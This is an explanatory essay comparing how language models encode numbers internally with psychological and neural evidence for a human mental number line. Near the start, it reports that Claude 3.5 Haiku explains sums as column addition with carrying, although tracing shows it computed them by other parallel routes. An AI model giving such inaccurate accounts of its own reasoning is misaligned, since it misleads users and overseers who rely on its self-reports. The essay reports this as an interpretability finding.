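# Number representations in language models compared with the human mental number line

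## What does it mean to represent a number, and how can two representations be compared?

Numerical cognition is the study of how people and other animals perceive, remember and calculate with numbers. A central hypothesis in the field is that people represent numbers as ordered positions along one dimension of magnitude, called the mental number line. Researchers have recently begun to examine how large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, represent numbers internally. Some report a line much like the human one, while others report circles, on which 47 can be closer to 57 than to 48.

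In both fields, a representation is roughly an internal state that varies with the thing it stands for and that the system uses later. A code is the rule that assigns a state to each number. Two systems can use different codes and still get the same answer to every sum, which makes their representations hard to compare.

A person who learned column addition at school solves 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing 5, and carrying 1 to get 95. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 95. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model combines two parallel computations, one that roughly estimates the sum and one that finds its exact last digit. Yet if a user asks how it reached 95, the model describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but learned to do them separately.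 Anthropic also cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Still, the example shows that a matching answer and explanation don't establish that a person and a model represent the numbers in the same form or use the same steps to add them.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, the units a language model reads. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that the model learns in training. Before training, the embedding of 47 has no particular relation to the embedding of 48. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The resulting vectors are called hidden states. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh,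 Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) examined Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries. The model uses the final token's last hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

Whether 347 is one token or three depends on the tokeniser. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that this method split numbers inconsistently in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, where 710 might have its own token and 711 might not. Developers have since imposed rules for splitting numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), recent Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.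 The counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show that the Gemma and Qwen models use one token per digit, as does Mistral, which adds a token for the leading space.

How a model splits numbers into tokens changes the task of adding them. For 347 + 231, a model with whole-number tokens has to predict 578 in one step, while a model with single-digit tokens can predict the 5 first and leave the other digits for later steps. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) therefore argues that the two kinds of model learn different arithmetic. Tokenization can also affect accuracy. When Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, its score rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent after they inserted commas that aligned the tokens of the two numbers with those of the answer. Many studies of number representations avoid this complication by using only numbers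 that are a single token, and so have one vector at each layer.

### Four candidate codes

A vector of 4,096 entries can encode a number in many ways. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a single-author preprint, lists published claims that language models use an evenly spaced line, a logarithmic line, a separate code for each digit, or a set of repeating waves, which amounts to positions on circles. The code determines which numbers are neighbours, for example whether 48, 57 or 470 is closest to 47.

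On an evenly spaced line, distance is the plain difference, and 48 is closest.

On a logarithmic line, the distance between a and b is |ln a − ln b|, so pairs with the same ratio are equally far apart. For example, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 10 and 20. Again 48 is closest to 47, and 470 is as far from 47 as 10 is from 1. Both lines put the three numbers in the same order, so this example doesn't distinguish them. Comparing pairs of different sizes does, because 4 and 5 are further apart on the logarithmic line (0.22) than 47 and 57 (0.19), although their plain difference is a tenth as large.

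A digit-by-digit code stores hundreds, tens and units separately. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) proposes a version in which each digit has its own circle of ten positions, with 9 next to 0. If 47 is written as 047, then 48 is one step away on the units circle and 57 is one step away on the tens circle, so both are equally close to 47. The number 470 is farther away because all three digits differ. Edit distance, a related measure, treats numbers purely as strings and counts the fewest character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into another. By this measure, 48, 57 and 470 are equally close to 47, because 470 needs only an extra 0.

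The remaining code places the whole number on several circles at once. The position of a number n on a circle of period T is n mod T, the remainder after dividing n by T. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives the example of 17 in its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. On circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, 17 sits at 1, 2, 7 and 17. On the same circles, 47 sits at 1, 2, 7 and 47, and 57 sits at 1, 2, 7 and 57, so 47 and 57 share a position on three of the four circles. The number 48 sits at 0, 3, 8 and 48, so it shares no position with 47.

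If every circle has a radius of 1, the squared distance between a and b on a circle of period T is 2 − 2cos(2π(a − b)/T). The last row below gives the square root of the sum of these squared distances over all the circles, and the digit row uses the same formula with three circles for the digits. The units differ from row to row, so distances are comparable only within a row.

| Code | 47 to 48 | 47 to 57 | 47 to 470 | Closest to 47 |
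|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 1 | 10 | 423 | 48 |
| Logarithmic line | 0.02 | 0.19 | 2.30 | 48 |
| One circle per digit | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.98 | 48 and 57 tie |
| Circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 2.40 | 0.62 | 3.46 | 57 |

The assumption that the circles are the same size is probably wrong. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted circles with these four periods to a language model and found that circles with longer periods were larger. If the circle of period 100 had about four times the radius of the others, 48 would replace 57 as the nearest neighbour of 47. Their fit, which they call a generalised helix, also includes a straight line, and 48 is closer to 47 than 57 is on that line too. Finding the nearest neighbour of 47 in a real model therefore requires measurement.

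### Reading a code from hidden states

Researchers often start with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A few dimensions can then stand in for thousands. Kantamneni and Tegmark applied it to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first component rises in a nearly straight line, but when they extended the range to 360, it jumped at 100. The result depends on which numbers are included, and the direction of greatest variation may not be the one that matters for a given task.

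A linear probe is a simple model that learns to predict a property, such as a number's value, from a hidden-state vector by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results. Accurate predictions for numbers outside the training set suggest that the vector contains the property in an accessible form. A good fit to the training numbers alone can be uninformative. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers to fit, and it fitted them perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not help in choosing between layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews one safeguard, which is to train the same probe on randomised labels and measure how accurate it still is.

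Probes can also fail when the embeddings contain a clear pattern. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several small networks on the same text, and the number embeddings in all of them developed a strong component that repeats every ten numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a probe recovered the last digit well, scoring 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In an LSTM, an older design, the repeating component was stronger, yet the probe did no better than chance. The LSTM's average vector for numbers ending in 7 differed from its average for numbers ending in 8, but the vectors within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped.

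The dimensions of a network do not correspond to those of a brain or a theory, so comparing them requires another method. In representational similarity analysis, the researcher makes a table of the distances between every pair of items in each system, then measures how well the two tables agree, often by correlating the rank order of their entries. Cacioli took 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, which make 325 pairs, and compared each model's table with one built from plain differences and another built from differences of logarithms. The rows for 47 above are parts of such tables.

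### Testing whether the model uses it

All these methods show what an observer can extract from a vector, but not whether the model uses that information. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing, because the probe and the model are separate systems, and a property that the probe finds may play no part in the model's predictions.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a representation by altering it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, such as 36 + 59, and saves part of its internal state, such as the hidden state at the token 36. The experimenter then runs the model on 12 + 59, replaces the hidden state at the token 12 with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from 71 towards 95. If it does, the saved state was sufficient to carry the difference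 between 36 and 12. Patching the state at 12 into the run on 36 + 59 tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can disagree, for instance when a network holds the same information in two places, and their results apply only to the kind of prompt tested. To test a particular code, Kantamneni and Tegmark patch in a reconstruction of the hidden state that keeps only what the code describes. If the answer still moves, the code has captured information that the model uses.

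In practice, a probe may read a number accurately from a representation that has only a limited effect on the model's output. Levy and Geva's probes recovered every digit of a number about 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B. They then edited hidden states to shift one digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model produced the exact intended number in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, though about half the results were close. Swapping in a random number would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, so the digit code clearly has some causal role, but Levy and Geva allow that the model may also hold the number in other forms. Cacioli found a starker mismatch. In early layers, pushing hidden states along the direction of magnitude affected the model's comparisons 4.1 times as much as pushing them in random directions. The ratio was only 1.2 in later layers, where the number line was clearest.

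### What stands in for these tools in people

Psychologists mostly have to infer from behaviour how people represent numbers. People are slower to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together (the distance effect), so response time can indirectly measure distance. Errors are also informative, because a system that works with magnitudes should give answers close to the correct one, while a system that works with digits should get a single digit wrong. The same reasoning applies to language models. Levy and Geva point out that when a sum comes to 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

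Similarity ratings come closest to the distance tables described above, because the participant fills in the table directly. They also work on any system that can answer questions. Marjieh and colleagues, for example, had six language models rate the similarity of pairs of numbers between 0 and 999. In another task, the participant marks where a number belongs on a drawn line. If the line runs from 1 to 100, a participant using an evenly spaced code would place 10 near the left end, while one using a logarithmic code would place it in the middle.

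Neural recordings show which cells or regions respond to which numbers. Like a probe, they show what information an observer can read from the activity, but on their own they don't show whether the brain uses it. Patching has no real equivalent in people, because brain injury and magnetic stimulation disturb whole areas of tissue, and no experimenter can copy the activity for 36 from one trial into another. Behavioural measures have a further weakness, because a slow or misplaced response may come from how the number is represented or from a later step, such as making the decision.

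### Three grades of sameness

Whether two systems represent numbers in the same way depends on how much has to match.

Two systems' number representations match in the loosest sense if the systems give the same answers. This kind of match is a matter of degree. On 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.0 per cent of the time and GPT-J 80.5 per cent. It also depends on the question. Marjieh and colleagues use the example of a chemist who needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and has to choose between 791 and 685. Even if it adds perfectly, a system that compares numbers by edit distance will choose 685, which differs from 785 by only one digit, although 791 is closer in value.

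Two systems match in a stricter sense if they have the same pattern of similarities, meaning that they agree on which numbers are close and which are far apart, regardless of which vectors or neurons represent them. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) argue in *The Representational Geometry of Number* that we should look to these relations for what representations share, because the relations between the numbers 1 to 9 stayed largely stable across tasks in the models they studied, while the vectors changed. If the nearest neighbour of 47 is 57 in a model but 48 for a person, the two fail this test.

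Two systems use the same procedure if they carry out the same steps. They can share a pattern of similarities between numbers and still use different procedures. Small transformers that learn modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do, place numbers on circles, but Kantamneni and Tegmark note that researchers have found two algorithms, known as Clock and Pizza, in different networks. If Anthropic's tracing is right, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different procedure from a person who carries the 1. But two people can also use different procedures. To add 36 and 59, one might carry the 1 while the other adds 60 to 36 and subtracts 1, and few would conclude from this that they have different concepts of number.

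## What is the evidence that people have a compressed mental number line?

Much of what psychologists know about which numbers are close together in people's minds comes from an easy task. Participants see two digits and press a key to show which is larger.

Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer published the founding experiment in 1967, in *Time Required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*. Participants took longer to compare 5 with 6 than 1 with 9, which simply remembering the order of the digits would not obviously explain. This distance effect appeared in errors as well as response times. When pairs were the same distance apart, participants did worse on those with larger digits, which is called the size effect.

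In a later experiment, *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016) analysed response times from 18 students who each made 720 comparisons between digits from 1 to 9. Each extra unit of distance made responses 16 to 24 milliseconds faster, and each extra unit in the sum of the two digits made them 5 to 9 milliseconds slower (95 per cent confidence intervals). By that estimate, comparing 8 with 9 takes roughly 60 to 110 milliseconds longer than comparing 2 with 3. The students chose the wrong digit in only 2.5 per cent of trials.

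Moyer and Landauer proposed that both effects come from the ratio of the two numbers. Under this ratio effect, 8 and 9 should be harder to compare than 2 and 3, because their ratio is 1.125 rather than 1.5, although both pairs differ by 1. They borrowed a formula from experiments on physical properties, in which response time rises in proportion to log(L/(L − S)), where L is the larger number and S the smaller. With natural logarithms, the expression equals 0.12 for 1 and 9, 1.10 for 2 and 3, and 2.20 for 8 and 9. Multiplying both numbers by ten does not change its value. According to *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System* (Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova, 2018), the formula correlated with the measured times at 0.75.

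People show the same effects when they compare arrays of dots too quickly to count them. Experimenters usually use five or more dots, because people recognise smaller groups at a glance, probably by a different process. Infants, other animals and adults whose languages have few number words can also tell quantities apart. Researchers usually explain these findings by proposing that an evolved system, the approximate number system, estimates quantities with error proportional to their size. Because digits and dots produce such similar results, the dominant view has been that people understand a digit by activating this system too.

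### From Weber's law to a logarithm

The ratio effect is an instance of Weber's law. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference in weight that a person can notice is a roughly constant fraction of the weight. In symbols, ΔI = kI, where I is the size of the stimulus, ΔI is the smallest noticeable change and k is the Weber fraction. If k is 0.20, a person can just tell 10 dots from 12, and 50 from 60.

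Gustav Fechner turned Weber's law into a claim about sensation by assuming that every just noticeable difference feels like a step of the same size. A small change dI in a stimulus of intensity I then adds c·dI/I to the sensation, for some constant c, and adding up the changes gives c·ln I plus a constant. Counting the steps also shows this logarithmic compression, in which equal ratios take up equal distances. With a Weber fraction of 0.20, each step multiplies the quantity by 1.2, so it takes 3.8 steps to get from 10 to 20 and another 3.8 to get from 20 to 40.

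Weber's law describes which differences people can detect. Fechner derived a logarithmic scale from it by assuming that just-detectable differences all feel equally large, and detection experiments don't test that assumption.

### Two lines that predict the same errors

Weber's law can also arise without compression. A number's position on the mental line may vary around a fixed point from one occasion to the next. People would then choose the wrong number when this noise puts the two numbers they are comparing in the wrong order.

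On a logarithmic line with constant noise, the number n has an average position of ln n, with a standard deviation of w. For two numbers a and b, with b the larger, the average gap is ln(b/a). The gap has a standard deviation of w√2 because both positions vary. Discriminability is the average gap divided by its standard deviation, or ln(b/a)/(w√2).

The scalar-noise account assumes an evenly spaced line, where the number n is at position n with standard deviation wn, so 9 is three times as noisy as 3. The gap between a and b is now b − a, and its standard deviation is w√(a² + b²). With r = b/a, discriminability is (r − 1)/(w√(1 + r²)), which again depends only on the ratio.

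The last column below shows the error rate each account predicts if w is 0.11, the value Krajcsi and colleagues estimated in 2016 from their students' errors.

| Pair | Logarithmic line, constant noise | Even line, proportional noise | Expected errors at w = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 0.083/w | 0.083/w | 22.5% on both |
| 2 and 3 | 0.287/w | 0.277/w | 0.5% and 0.6% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.490/w | 0.447/w | under 0.01% on both |
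| 1 and 9 | 1.554/w | 0.883/w | practically none |

The two accounts make almost the same predictions for comparing 8 and 9. Their predictions differ a great deal for 1 and 9, but nobody makes errors on that pair that could distinguish them. Response times don't settle the question either, because researchers disagree about how to convert positions on a number line into times. Krajcsi and colleagues (2018) treat the two accounts as alternative ways of implementing the same system. The distance, size and ratio effects are therefore evidence for some noisy code of magnitude, but comparison data cannot by themselves show that its spacing is compressed.

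### Neurons tuned to number

Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded from single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys that had learned to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. Many neurons there fire most for a particular number of dots and progressively less for numbers further from it.

The shape of this decline gives information about spacing that comparison errors do not. On a logarithmic line, 4 is closer to 3 than 2 is (0.29 against 0.41), so a neuron that prefers 3 should respond more to four dots than to two. On an evenly spaced line, 2 and 4 are equally close to 3, so the simplest prediction is that the neuron responds equally to both, however noisy it is. Nieder and Miller found that a compressed scale best described both the neurons' responses and the monkeys' own judgements. I think this is stronger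 evidence for compression than any comparison experiment, although it comes from trained monkeys and very small numbers. It also doesn't establish that the scale is logarithmic, because a power function compresses large numbers in a similar way and is a serious alternative.

In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter and colleagues (2018) recorded from the medial temporal lobe of neurosurgical patients while they did simple calculations. Some neurons responded selectively to the number of dots, and a separate group responded selectively to numerals. The number of dots was easier to decode from the activity than the numeral was. The researchers suggest that the two groups' tuning may explain why people perceive the size of a set only approximately but can treat a numeral as exact.

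Brain imaging has produced a similar disagreement on a coarser scale. Early studies found that dots and digits activate the same parts of the parietal lobe, which seemed to support a single system. Krajcsi and colleagues cite later studies that used more sensitive methods and found only format-specific activity. The same region can contain separate populations of neurons for dots and digits, so the earlier overlap is weaker evidence for a single system than it first appeared.

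### Placing numbers on a drawn line

Asking people to mark numbers on a drawn line seems to measure directly how they space them. Robert Siegler and John Opfer gave this task to schoolchildren and adults in *The Development of Numerical Estimation* (2003), using lines from 0 to 100 and from 0 to 1,000. *Money counts* (Grimalda, Ottoboni and colleagues, 2025) reports that second and fourth graders spaced numbers fairly evenly on the shorter line, but a logarithmic curve fitted their answers better on the longer one. Sixth graders and adults spaced numbers close to evenly on both lines.

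The same children's answers therefore looked logarithmic on one line and linear on the other, which is hard to explain if the answers copy a fixed internal line. The children may have a compressed sense of number that they learn to correct for familiar ranges, or they may use different strategies.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues gave the task to the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with few number words and limited access to schools (*Log or Linear?*, 2008). The line had one dot at its left end and ten at its right. On average, participants placed numbers logarithmically, which puts 3 almost halfway along the line, whereas even spacing puts it less than a quarter of the way. According to Grimalda and colleagues, even participants with schooling did this for Munduruku number words, but those with more years of schooling placed Portuguese number words evenly. Dehaene and colleagues concluded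 that logarithmic mapping is universal and perhaps innate, and that people learn even spacing through education.

Barth and Paladino have a different explanation for placements of this kind. Someone who marks 10 on a line from 0 to 100 is judging what proportion 10 is of 100, and people's judgements of proportions have known biases. In a common model, a true proportion p produces the estimate p^β/(p^β + (1 − p)^β). If β is 0.5, the participant places 10 at 25, 50 at 50 and 90 at 75. The lower half of this curve looks compressed, even though the model doesn't assume a logarithmic line.

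The logarithmic and proportion explanations make different predictions for large numbers. On a line from 1 to 100, the logarithmic model places 90 at about 98, too far to the right, while the proportion model with β at 0.5 places it too far to the left. The proportion model can also explain why answers become more evenly spaced with age. Children who learn to use the midpoint as a reference judge proportions within each half separately, which makes their errors smaller.

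Researchers who still fit logarithms reply that the choice of model often makes little practical difference. Grimalda and colleagues cite evidence that scores from the logarithmic and proportional models correlate, and that the same factors predict both. They also point out that people place small numbers too far to the right and bunch large numbers together, and that a logarithm captures both of these features, the most visible in the answers. This is a reasonable defence of using a logarithm to summarise how people perform on the task, but it doesn't show that people have a logarithmic line in their heads. Grimalda and colleagues accept that this remains in dispute.

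A third explanation is that the compression comes from the sequence of trials. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, describe earlier work by Cicchini and colleagues, who attribute the curve to people blending the current number with those they have just seen.

### Exact numbers without a line

Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, raised the more basic objection that some people don't spread numbers along a line at all. They worked with the Yupno, who live in a remote valley in Papua New Guinea, have number words beyond twenty and had no practice of precise measurement. To check that participants understood exact numbers, the researchers played recorded number words from 1 to 10 and asked them to take that many pieces of fruit from a pile. The 14 unschooled adults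 who passed were right 96 per cent of the time.

The researchers then showed each person a 22-centimetre line, described it as a path, and explained that 1 belonged at the left end and 10 at the right. Ten of the 14 unschooled adults failed three times in a row to repeat these two placements with at least one kind of stimulus (words, dots or tones). Nearly all of those who succeeded with the standard instructions used only the ends of the line. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median position was 1.07 for the number 1, 9.82 for the number 2, and about 10 for everything from 3 upwards. Six Yupno adults with more schooling used the whole line, and their placements followed a compressed curve.

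Núñez and colleagues argue that the Munduruku results contain the same pattern, with answers concentrated at the two ends of the line in 13 of 35 runs. Averaging can hide this pattern. If everyone puts 1 at the left end, half put 2 at the right end and three-quarters put 3 there, the average position follows a curve that looks compressed, even though nobody pointed to the middle of the line. The dots drawn at the ends of the Munduruku line may also have helped participants match what they saw.

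Núñez and colleagues anticipated the objection that the Yupno had misunderstood the task, so they gave six of the unschooled adults fuller instructions, including a demonstration that 5 goes in the middle. Five of the six still failed to match the ends, and the sixth sorted numbers into three groups, at the left, middle and right. I think a better objection is that the task tests whether people connect numbers with a drawn line. The Yupno might still compare quantities using an internal code in which large numbers are harder to tell apart, which the study did not test. The results are strong evidence against the claim that everyone spontaneously maps numbers onto a line, and they show that a person can have exact number concepts without doing so. They provide much less evidence about the approximate number system.

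### Small on the left, large on the right

The mental number line is also supposed to have a direction. Dehaene, Bossini and Giraux (1993), in *The Mental Representation of Parity and Number Magnitude*, asked people to press one key for odd digits and another for even ones. Participants responded faster to small digits with the left hand and to large digits with the right, even though the digit's size was irrelevant to the task. What counted as small depended on the range of digits. Participants responded faster to 4 and 5 with the right hand when the range was 0 to 5, but with the left hand when it was 4 to 9.

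Some researchers think this direction is innate, partly because newborns in one study looked to the left when they saw fewer dots and to the right when they saw more. *Spatial concepts of number, size, and time in an indigenous culture* (Pitt, Ferrigno and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with the Tsimane', farmer-foragers in the Bolivian Amazon who have little experience of reading or other left-to-right practices. Participants arranged blocks bearing one to five dots in a row of five slots. Every American adult put the smaller numbers on the left. The 96 Tsimane' adults, and 31 American children aged three to five, were as likely to put them on the right as on the left.

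Depending on the group and the task, participants put between 47 and 100 per cent of the rows of blocks in perfect order, against 1.5 per cent expected by chance. In a further experiment, 60 Tsimane' participants arranged cards by number, size and age, and used the same direction for all three in only 42 per cent of cases. People seem to put numbers in order in space readily and to learn the direction from their culture. Pitt and colleagues suggest that the findings in newborns may reflect a different process, since no one can instruct an infant to respond to number.

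None of this is evidence for or against compression. The slots were equally spaced, so participants could only choose the order. The faster left and right responses might not require a line either. Krajcsi and colleagues note that these responses could come from linking the idea "left" with "small" and "right" with "large".

### Do digits use the same system as dots?

That suggestion is part of a broader challenge to the number-line account of digits, which mostly doesn't dispute the account of dots. Krajcsi and colleagues propose that people store digits in a discrete semantic system, a network of separate nodes rather like a mental dictionary. On this view, digits only appear to show a ratio effect, because two unrelated effects happen to add up to something similar.

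The size effect would arise because small numbers occur more often than large ones, and people process familiar symbols faster. The distance effect would come from associations. In most comparisons involving them, 9 was the larger number and 1 the smaller, so people strongly associate 9 with "large" and 1 with "small". This makes it easy to choose between 9 and 1, whereas 5 and 6 have similar associations and are harder to tell apart.

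This account is hard to distinguish from the ratio account in experiments that use ordinary digits. In a simple version, performance depends on the distance between the digits a and b plus 1/a + 1/b, which stands for their frequencies. The absolute correlation between its predictions and those of Moyer and Landauer's formula is 0.89. When Krajcsi and colleagues fitted both accounts to their students' response times, the best version of each explained 88 to 89 per cent of the variation. Results from the past sixty years that fit the ratio formula well could therefore have fit this account almost as well.

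Those data already posed a difficulty for the ratio account. A Weber fraction of 0.11 implies errors in more than a fifth of comparisons between 8 and 9 (see the table above). Krajcsi and colleagues point out that people tell 8 from 9 with fairly high precision, and ask how such an imprecise system could do this. Defenders of a single system can reply that it might be more precise for symbols than for dots, but greater precision alone doesn't make the predicted pattern of errors for digits match the observed one. In their 2018 experiments, Krajcsi and colleagues found that the ratio account described comparisons of dots relatively well but was systematically off for digits.

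To separate frequency from value, Krajcsi and colleagues taught students symbols for 1 to 9 from writing systems that most of them didn't know. The students then compared pairs of these symbols. For 14 students, every symbol appeared equally often. For another 13, the frequencies resembled those in everyday life, and the base rate for 1 was ten times that for 9. If the size effect comes from ratios, it should appear in both groups, because 8 and 9 have the same ratio however often people see them.

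With equal frequencies, there was a distance effect but no detectable size effect. The estimated effect of each extra unit in the sum ranged from speeding responses by 27 milliseconds to slowing them by 14. With everyday frequencies, each extra unit slowed responses by 28 to 50 milliseconds. The difference between the groups was significant for both response times and errors.

The groups were small, and the students might have treated the nine new shapes as an ordered list, like the letters of an alphabet, without connecting them with quantities. Krajcsi and colleagues checked this by testing whether a new symbol sped up the response to an ordinary digit of similar value. The effect was in the expected direction but was not significant in either group. A later experiment by Kojouharova and Krajcsi is better evidence against the objection. They changed the frequencies of ordinary digits and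 found that the size effect changed there too, though participants already had years of experience with those digits.

Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, applied the same approach to distance. They taught students symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, omitting 4, 5 and 6. If ease of comparison depends on value, 3 and 7 should be easy to compare because they are four units apart. If it depends on how strongly each number is associated with being the smaller one, 3 and 7 should be as hard to compare as 2 and 3, because 2 is the smaller number in 80 per cent of its comparisons, 3 in 60 per cent and 7 in 40 per cent.

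Response times followed the associations, with a model based on them explaining 82 per cent of the variation, against 46 per cent for a model based on values. The same was true with ordinary digits (92 against 75 per cent). The results for errors were mixed. Neither model fit them significantly better in the first experiment, the value model fit better in a replication with 32 students, and the association model fit better with ordinary digits. Krajcsi and Kojouharova think response times are the more sensitive measure in a task with so few errors. That is plausible, but their evidence against any role for value would be stronger if the two measures agreed.

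Those who believe in a single system can point to links between the formats. People who are better at comparing dots also tend to be better at school mathematics, and in one study training with dots improved symbolic arithmetic. But in two studies of children, performance on the two comparison tasks did not correlate. *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison* (Garsmeur, Morand and Knops, 2026) discusses a compromise in which people learn digits by linking them to approximate quantities, and the link weakens with practice. Frequency and compression can also be compatible explanations, since Piantadosi has argued that the frequencies of number words could themselves favour a logarithmic code.

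### Where the size effect comes from

Until recently, both sides assumed that frequency had no influence on how people compare dots. Krajcsi and Kojouharova tested this in their 2026 paper. They first repeated the experiment with a gap, using arrays of 5, 10, 15, 35, 40 and 45 dots. In 28 students, a model based on values explained 62 per cent of the variation in response times, while one based on associations explained 44 per cent. Errors showed the same pattern. People's comparisons of dots therefore reflected the gap in values, although their comparisons of digits apparently had not.

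They then tested 61 students in three groups, which saw small numbers of dots more often, large numbers more often, or all numbers equally often. Frequency changed the size effect in response times, which was largest in the group that saw mostly small numbers. But if frequency were the only cause, the effect should have vanished when all numbers were equally common and reversed when large numbers were more common, and it did neither. The influence of frequency was greatest in the first quarter of the session and had faded by the last.

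Neither the distance effect nor the size effect in errors changed detectably. Krajcsi and Kojouharova explain this with a standard model of quick decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Better evidence makes people faster and more accurate, while a lower threshold makes them faster but slightly less accurate. People were faster and more accurate on frequent digits, which suggests better evidence. With dots, they were faster but not more accurate, which suggests a lower threshold, or less time spent seeing the dots and pressing the key. This part of the argument is tentative, because the unequal numbers of trials made it impossible to fit the model reliably, and the main difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.039).

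Krajcsi and Kojouharova attribute the size effect to at least three sources: the ratio of the quantities, a change in the decision for frequent arrays of dots, and a separate effect of frequency on symbols. A size effect alone therefore no longer shows that someone is using a compressed or proportionally noisy number line, even with dots. There is still good evidence that ratio contributes to the effect for dots, but Krajcsi and Kojouharova say that any such contribution has yet to be demonstrated for digits.

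Garsmeur and colleagues examined the same question by comparing individuals. If one ratio effect produces both the distance effect and the size effect, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. Krajcsi had earlier found this pattern for dots but not for the digits 1 to 9. Garsmeur and colleagues suspected that single digits might be too familiar and too few to reveal it, so they added two-digit numbers and decimals. In the table, a negative correlation means the two effects were strong in the same people.

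| Comparison | Dots | Numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit numbers against 55 | −0.65 | −0.01 |
| Single digits against each other | −0.81 | −0.19 |
| Decimals against 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.14 |

All three correlations for dots were significant and none of the correlations for numerals were, although the results for dots and decimals in the last row overlap within their margins of error. Comparing decimals with each other did give a significant correlation, but in the wrong direction. Garsmeur and colleagues attribute this to people comparing the digits one position at a time.

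The comparisons with 55 also allowed a more direct test of compression. If the line is compressed, numbers above 55 lie closer together than those below it, so response times should change less from one number to the next. They did, both for numerals (2.3 milliseconds per number above 55 and 3.6 below) and for dots (7.0 and 8.8). Compression also predicts slower responses overall for numbers above 55, because they are closer to 55 in ratio than numbers equally far below it. People were slower above 55 with dots, but slightly faster with numerals.

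The exception in this study came from the 25 of 44 people who individually showed both a distance effect and a size effect when comparing single digits. Among them, the two effects correlated at −0.71, almost as strongly as for dots. Garsmeur and colleagues suggest that some people may still use approximate magnitudes when they compare digits, while others have come to rely on a separate system for symbols. If so, people do not all share one code for numbers. The analysis was exploratory and the group was small, and the experiments with two-digit numbers and decimals had too few such people to repeat it.

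## What do people represent about numbers besides magnitude?

Besides knowing how large numbers are, people know that 8 is even, that 9 is a square and that 47 and 57 end in the same digit. Comparison tasks test how people represent size, and the results might look much the same if people knew nothing else about numbers. Psychologists have studied this other knowledge less, mostly by asking people which numbers seem alike or whether a number is odd.

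### Which numbers seem alike

Shepard, Kilpatric and Cunningham (1975), in *The internal representation of numbers*, asked adults to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers from 0 to 9, shown as digits, words or groups of dots. They analysed the ratings with multidimensional scaling, which turns similarity ratings into a map with similar items close together. If people judged similarity only by size, the ten numbers would lie in order along a line or a curve. Any other property that affected the ratings would change the map, for instance by moving all the even numbers to one side.

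When participants judged how the digits looked, the map reflected curves and enclosed spaces. When they judged the numbers as abstract concepts, it reflected size, parity (odd or even), and powers of two and three, and zero stood apart. In *Beyond Magnitude*, Murphy, Rogers and colleagues (2015) point out that only four people took part, all Shepard's colleagues or students at Stanford, who probably knew more mathematics than most. The properties also overlap, since 2, 4 and 8 are both even and powers of two, so the researcher has to decide which property explains a cluster.

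Such ratings can also be described by additive clustering instead of a map. In additive clustering, each number belongs to several overlapping groups, and the similarity of two numbers is the sum of the weights of the groups they share. For example, 2 and 8 could seem alike because both are even and both are powers of two, without being close together in any space. *Learning the structure of similarity*, by Tenenbaum, presents a method for finding such groups. A model with eight groups explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in ratings of the numbers 0 to 9. Eight groups give a model a lot of freedom to fit 45 pairs, but the result still shows that we can't tell from similarity ratings alone whether people store parity as a position on a map or as a label.

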